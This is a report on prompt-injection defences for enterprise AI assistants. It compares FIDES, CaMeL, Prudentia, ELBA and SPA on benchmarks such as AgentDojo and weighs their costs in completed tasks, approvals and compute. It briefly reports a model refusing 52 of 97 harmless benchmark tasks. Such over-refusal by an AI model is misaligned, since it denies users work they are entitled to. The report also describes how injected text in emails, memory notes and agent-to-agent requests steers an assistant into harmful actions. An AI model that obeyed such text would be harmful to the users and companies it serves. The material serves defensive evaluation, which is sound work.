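Halvard could keep two logs. The first would hold identifiers, versions, hashes, labels and recipients, and the security team could search it. The second would hold the text, and would open only for a named investigation with a second person's approval. Microsoft similarly separates audit records from prompt text. The assistant should not be able to change either log. Wang and colleagues found that few of the systems they surveyed reported any way to detect tampering with their records.

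The text log should have a short retention limit, though deleting the text makes an exact rerun impossible. The other log has to last longer, because an injection may sit in memory for months before it takes effect. Microsoft's pay-as-you-go plan for non-Microsoft AI applications, for example, keeps audit records for 180 days, according to its documentation. If a memory note lasts longer than the record of the session that created it, nobody may be able to tell where the note came from. Halvard should keep that record for as long as the note exists, or delete the note when the record expires.

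The text log will also contain the injection. If an investigator asks an AI assistant to summarise the log, the attacker's instruction enters that assistant's context, so the log needs to be labelled as untrusted too.

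## What does a narrower context cost in usefulness?

Halvard would have fewer passages to log, trace and delete if its assistant read less. But much office work depends on the messages the assistant would stop reading. Ken Archer, a Microsoft product manager, called this a "fundamental trade-off" in December 2024 (quoted by Ho in *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*).

A source limit narrows the context by removing documents, and a scanner's false alarms narrow it by removing harmless ones. CaMeL, FIDES and SPA keep the documents available but hide untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Most published measurements are of this last approach, so they are weaker evidence of what a company loses when it disconnects a source.

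### What the studies count

Studies of these defences report some or all of six quantities:

- completion without an attack, the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant finishes correctly;
- completion under attack, the share of runs containing an injection in which it finishes the user's task without harmful side effects;
- attack success, the share of those runs in which the attacker reaches the goal;
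- the number of actions a person has to approve;
- delay, often given as the number of turns the model takes;
- computing cost, in tokens or money.

No single quantity is enough, since an assistant that refuses every request never falls for an attack.

### AgentDojo as a stand-in for office work

Most of the figures come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files (40 tasks), the messaging program Slack (21), travel booking (20) and a bank account (16). *AgentDojo* pairs these tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 attack cases. After each run, a program rather than a language model checks the assistant's answer and the state of the simulated accounts, so an injection can't fool the check.

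AgentDojo's tasks are small by office standards. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that they average three steps. The data for a task is at most about 7,000 tokens, whereas Halvard's forty-page price list alone would be about 25,000, at four characters per token. AgentDojo therefore doesn't test how well an assistant handles a large archive.

Some scores under attack are also too low for reasons unrelated to the defence. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the user asks the assistant to pay a bill, but the injection overwrites the bill, so even a perfect assistant couldn't know what to pay. Scores also depend on where the injection is placed. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models in a deliberately messier environment. Injections in email bodies made them fail 3.6% of the tasks they had passed in a clean copy, while injections in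 text messages made them fail 24.3%.

New models may also recognise the test. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a version of AgentDojo, which suggests that the model associates the environment with attacks.

In the FIDES test, Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted only if at least one of AgentDojo's injections targets it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, so it would have to distrust more of them, and its assistant would probably complete fewer tasks.

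### Tasks completed with and without the defence

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, February 2026) added a planner called Prudentia to FIDES. FIDES's own planner doesn't receive the rules that the software enforces, so it often plans actions that break them. Prudentia receives the labels and the rules, and looks for a plan that complies. Three other studies report results with 2026 models. *Language-Based Agent Control* reran CaMeL alongside its own system, ELBA. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reran CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks that a lead agent divides among four specialists. Girrens and Wang tested SPA.

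| Defence | Measured by | Model | Tasks | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES (history) | Costa and colleagues, May 2025 | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 82% | 52% |
| FIDES | Kolluri and colleagues, February 2026 | GPT-5 | AgentDojo | 72.3% | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | Kolluri and colleagues, February 2026 | GPT-5 | AgentDojo | 72.3% | 72.7% |
| CaMeL | *Language-Based Agent Control*, May 2026, later revised | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4, Sonnet 5 | AgentDojo, Slack only | 13–17 of 21* | 4–6 of 21 |
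| ELBA | *Language-Based Agent Control*, May 2026, later revised | The same four | AgentDojo, Slack only | 14–18 of 21* | 8–10 of 21 |
| SPA | Girrens and Wang, August 2026 | GPT-5.4 nano | AgentDojo | 53.0%* | 29.0% |
| CaMeL | *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, October 2026 | Five, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to Fable 5 | AssetOpsBench | Baseline | 21.6 points lower on average |

All results are from runs without an attack, and the defended assistant gets no human approvals. An asterisk marks a baseline that is the same system with its policy checks switched off, rather than an ordinary unprotected assistant. The first row averages the four settings, weighted by their number of tasks.

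Usefulness falls because the planning model has to work without seeing the text, and because the software then refuses some of the actions it plans. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* measured only the first effect, because it ran CaMeL without restrictive policies. This loss shrinks as models improve. It averaged 21.6 points across all five models but 13.4 for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5.

Better models help less with refused actions. On the Slack tasks, CaMeL's policies cut completion by more than half even with Opus 4.8. SPA's checks rejected about 53% of all runs before any tool ran, usually because the plan would pass untrusted text to a tool that requires trusted input. Prudentia's result shows that a planner can avoid many refusals if it has access to the rules, but some tasks have no compliant plan.

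A defense with a weaker guarantee can let the assistant complete more tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks and stopped all 629 attacks. SecureClaw's own design completed 59 tasks and let four attacks succeed. Progent, which restricts the assistant's tools, also completed 59 but let 24 attacks succeed.

All four models in *Language-Based Agent Control* resisted AgentDojo's Slack attacks even with the policies off. The paper therefore used ELBA to simulate the worst case, in which any part of the assistant that reads an injection carries it out. Up to 42% of injections then succeeded without policies. None succeeded once the policies were on, but task completion fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. For a company that expects determined attackers, this is probably the most useful comparison in the group, because it measures the gain in security and the loss in task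 completion in the same runs.

### Tasks that depend on what the text says

In 2025, FIDES reduced task completion on AgentDojo by 16 points in the workspace setting, 29 in travel, and about 46 in both banking and Slack. Costa and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether the assistant must read untrusted text to decide what to do next. It must do so in only 5% of workspace tasks, compared with 44% in banking and 43% in Slack.

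Many banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES correctly blocks the resulting payment, because the software can't distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one. Only 10% of travel tasks depend on untrusted text in this way, and much of the loss there came from GPT-4o's poor handling of hidden text. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with o1, a stronger reasoning model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

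Under strict rules, the assistant at Halvard should therefore still handle "send the supplier's data sheet to the engineers" fairly well, because it can forward the file without reading it, but it would mostly fail at "do what the customer asks in this ticket."

### When less text improves the answer

Hiding text can also help the assistant complete its task. Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on WASP, a set of browser tasks on copies of Reddit and the software site GitLab. The user asks for an upvote or a comment, and an attacker has put instructions in the posts. Prudentia hides everything that site users wrote. The completion rate rose in seven of the eight combinations of model and site and stayed the same in the eighth. The largest gain was from 25.0% to 58.3%, with o3-mini on Reddit. They explain that the injected instructions often confused the unprotected assistant. These tasks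 are the easiest case for hiding text, because the assistant can upvote a post without knowing what it says.

Harmless text can also make answers worse. A search returns a limited number of passages, so an irrelevant one may displace one needed for the answer. A passage that closely matches the question but concerns the wrong year or product is worse. If a buyer asks for the current price of a bearing and the context contains both the January and March price lists, the assistant may quote the outdated January price.

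Karunanidhi's false memories caused harm this way. He had those memories written to mislead, so old price lists should do less harm. But an outdated figure still competes with the correct one for the same places in the search results.

Careful selection can remove much of the text at little cost. Qualcomm's MINE, for example, barely changed its largest model's accuracy on harmless texts.

Restricting the assistant to a reliable source can also prevent errors. In a test on 100 requests for lists of computer science papers, ELBA could cite only entries it had fetched from DBLP, a bibliographic database, and none of its 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier. An ordinary assistant with web search wrote its own citations and got 19 of 1,002 wrong. Halvard could likewise require the assistant to copy part numbers from its own catalogue.

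These gains come from selecting text by relevance or reliability. A rule that excludes outside email filters by sender instead, so it removes the current offer along with the advertising.

### Two questions under the same rule

Suppose Halvard turns on Purview's rule against outside email. An employee asks how much notice she must give before parental leave, and a sales manager asks for a summary of where Halvard stands with its ten largest customers. The following counts are invented.

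| Passages the answer needs | Leave question | Sales summary |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel pages | 4 | 0 |
| Internal sales records | 0 | 12 |
| Customers' emails that colleagues forwarded | 0 | 4 |
| Emails directly from customers | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 4 | 30 |
| Lost under the rule | 0 | 14 |

The employee loses nothing. The sales manager loses 14 of 30 passages, or 47%, and the remaining 16 may mislead her. Internal records show what customers ordered, but customers complain, ask for discounts and mention competitors in their emails. If one of the 14 excluded emails cancels an order, the summary could list that order as secure. Copilot would show that a policy had excluded some content, but the manager would still have to search her inbox to find out what was missing.

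An average over all questions would hide this difference. If Halvard's staff ask 900 leave questions and request 100 sales summaries in a month, the rule affects 10% of questions and removes 21% of needed passages overall, but it affects all of the summaries and none of the leave questions. Halvard should apply the rule where it removes no needed passages and protect the summaries another way, such as by limiting what the assistant can send.

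### Approvals, and people who stop reading them

The table of results treats a blocked action as a failure, but the software could ask a person to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues therefore measure the share of tasks an assistant completes with no more than *k* approvals:

TCR@*k* = (number of tasks completed with *v* ≤ *k*) / *n*.

Here *n* is the number of tasks, and *v* is the number of actions in a task that the software couldn't clear by itself. TCR@0 counts only tasks the assistant finishes without approvals, and TCR@∞ allows any number of them.

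One objection to earlier studies is that they compared the share of tasks a defended assistant completed without human approval (TCR@0) with the share an undefended assistant completed with unlimited approvals (TCR@∞). In practice, many undefended assistants also ask before every consequential action. When those requests are counted, the undefended assistant running GPT-5 completed 35.1% of tasks without asking, compared with 57.1% for FIDES and 72.7% for Prudentia, which are both defended.

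This correction is fair for a company that already requires approvals. It doesn't apply to a company whose assistant would otherwise act without approval, protected by a scanner, because that company would still lose 15 points with FIDES.

| Assistant, with GPT-5 | Approvals over all completed tasks | Completed with any number of approvals | Completed with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 52.0 | 72.3% | 35.1% |
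| Same assistant with labels | 40.4 | 72.3% | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 41.3 | 78.9% | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 7.3 | 80.0% | 72.7% |

The undefended assistant needed about three approvals for every four tasks it completed, while Prudentia needed about one for every eleven. If Halvard's staff gave the assistant a thousand similar tasks a day, they would face about 740 approval requests without Prudentia and 94 with it.

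The difference affects security as well as convenience, because more requests lead to more of what Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue, the habit of approving without reading. They cite earlier research on security fatigue among computer users and on alerts in clinical software. Their own experiment has no human participants. It assumes that a person would approve every legitimate action and catch every malicious one, so it measures how often the assistant asks for approval but not whether people decide correctly. If the buyer approves her thirtieth request of the day without reading it, a malicious action that the software had correctly stopped can go ahead.

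Prudentia reduces the number of requests partly by asking the user to endorse a text instead of each action that follows from it. If an email contains a to-do list of ten items, one endorsement can replace ten approvals. This may well be better, because the user is more likely to make one decision carefully than ten. But if the user endorses an email that contains an injection, the software treats the whole text as trusted and doesn't check what the assistant does with it.

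### Delay, computing, copies and labels

Prudentia's good results require longer prompts and extra planning steps. With GPT-4o, it took about twice as many turns per task as a simple assistant with labels and cost four to ten times as much. Even the most expensive setting cost just over six cents a task, so the delay would probably bother Halvard more than the bill. ELBA, which lets the model reconsider after reading, took about three times as long as CaMeL.

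The overhead can be much higher when the assistant operates a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a CaMeL-based assistant and 29.6 times for a FIDES-based one. The FIDES-based assistant calls the planning model at every step with the full history, whereas the CaMeL-based one calls it once.

Separate stores also make more work for the staff who maintain the system. If Halvard keeps one each for sales, purchasing and engineering, all three may need the product catalogue. Someone has to make sure a price change reaches every copy, or two employees will get different answers to the same question. Halvard would also have to remove a poisoned document from each store that has a copy.

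Separate agents need a secure way to pass text to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows that several agents can each be safe under CaMeL while an injection still passes from one to the next as part of a request. Its fix is to send instructions and data through separate channels. This lowered completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models, which is a small loss for closing the gap.

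Labels and tool rules also need upkeep. For WASP, Kolluri and colleagues had to sort twelve browser actions into seven that could have consequences and five that couldn't. They counted scrolling and hovering as harmless because they assumed an attacker can't change what those actions do on the two sites. That assumption may not hold on other sites. CaMeL also needs a description of what each tool returns, because it writes its program before it sees any results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls writing these descriptions a modest, one-time job. In an office, someone would have to update them whenever a supplier's portal or a ticketing system changed its format.

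### A trial on the company's own requests

Halvard could measure most of these costs before it chose a design. It would need a few hundred real requests from the past months, sampled separately for each kind of task so that common leave questions don't crowd out rare contract comparisons. The trial could run as follows:

1. For each request, someone who knows the work lists the facts a good answer must contain and the passages that supply them. She should search the original systems, because the assistant's own search may already have missed something.
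2. The company freezes a copy of the documents and replaces email and other tools with simulated ones.
3. It runs every request with the full context, with the proposed source limits, and with the proposed limits on actions, several times each because models vary.
4. Graders who don't know which setting produced an answer mark it right or wrong. Software records the needed passages lost, the approvals requested, the time and the cost.
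5. The company repeats the runs with injections in the documents, taking care not to overwrite anything the task needs.

Halvard should compare the settings request by request. Let *b* be the number of requests that only the full context answers correctly, and *c* the number that only the narrower one does. The net loss is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a 95% margin of roughly

1.96 · √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

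Suppose that among 200 requests, narrowing the context spoils 30 answers and corrects 10. The net loss is 10 percentage points, give or take 6, but the two separate counts are more useful. The 30 spoiled answers show which sources the company should keep available for which tasks, and the 10 corrected ones may reveal outdated or misleading documents that it could remove for everyone.

The graders should also separate wrong answers from answers that admit something is missing. A sales manager who reads "I could not see the customers' emails" can open them herself, but she may send a confident summary that omits a cancelled order straight to the board.

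To test how staff handle approval requests, Halvard could mix some that they should reject into an ordinary week's work and count how many they approve. It would need to repeat the trial when it changes models, because results can vary by model. Prudentia completed 42.5% of AgentDojo's tasks without approvals on GPT-4o, fewer than FIDES, but 72.7% on GPT-5, far more than FIDES.
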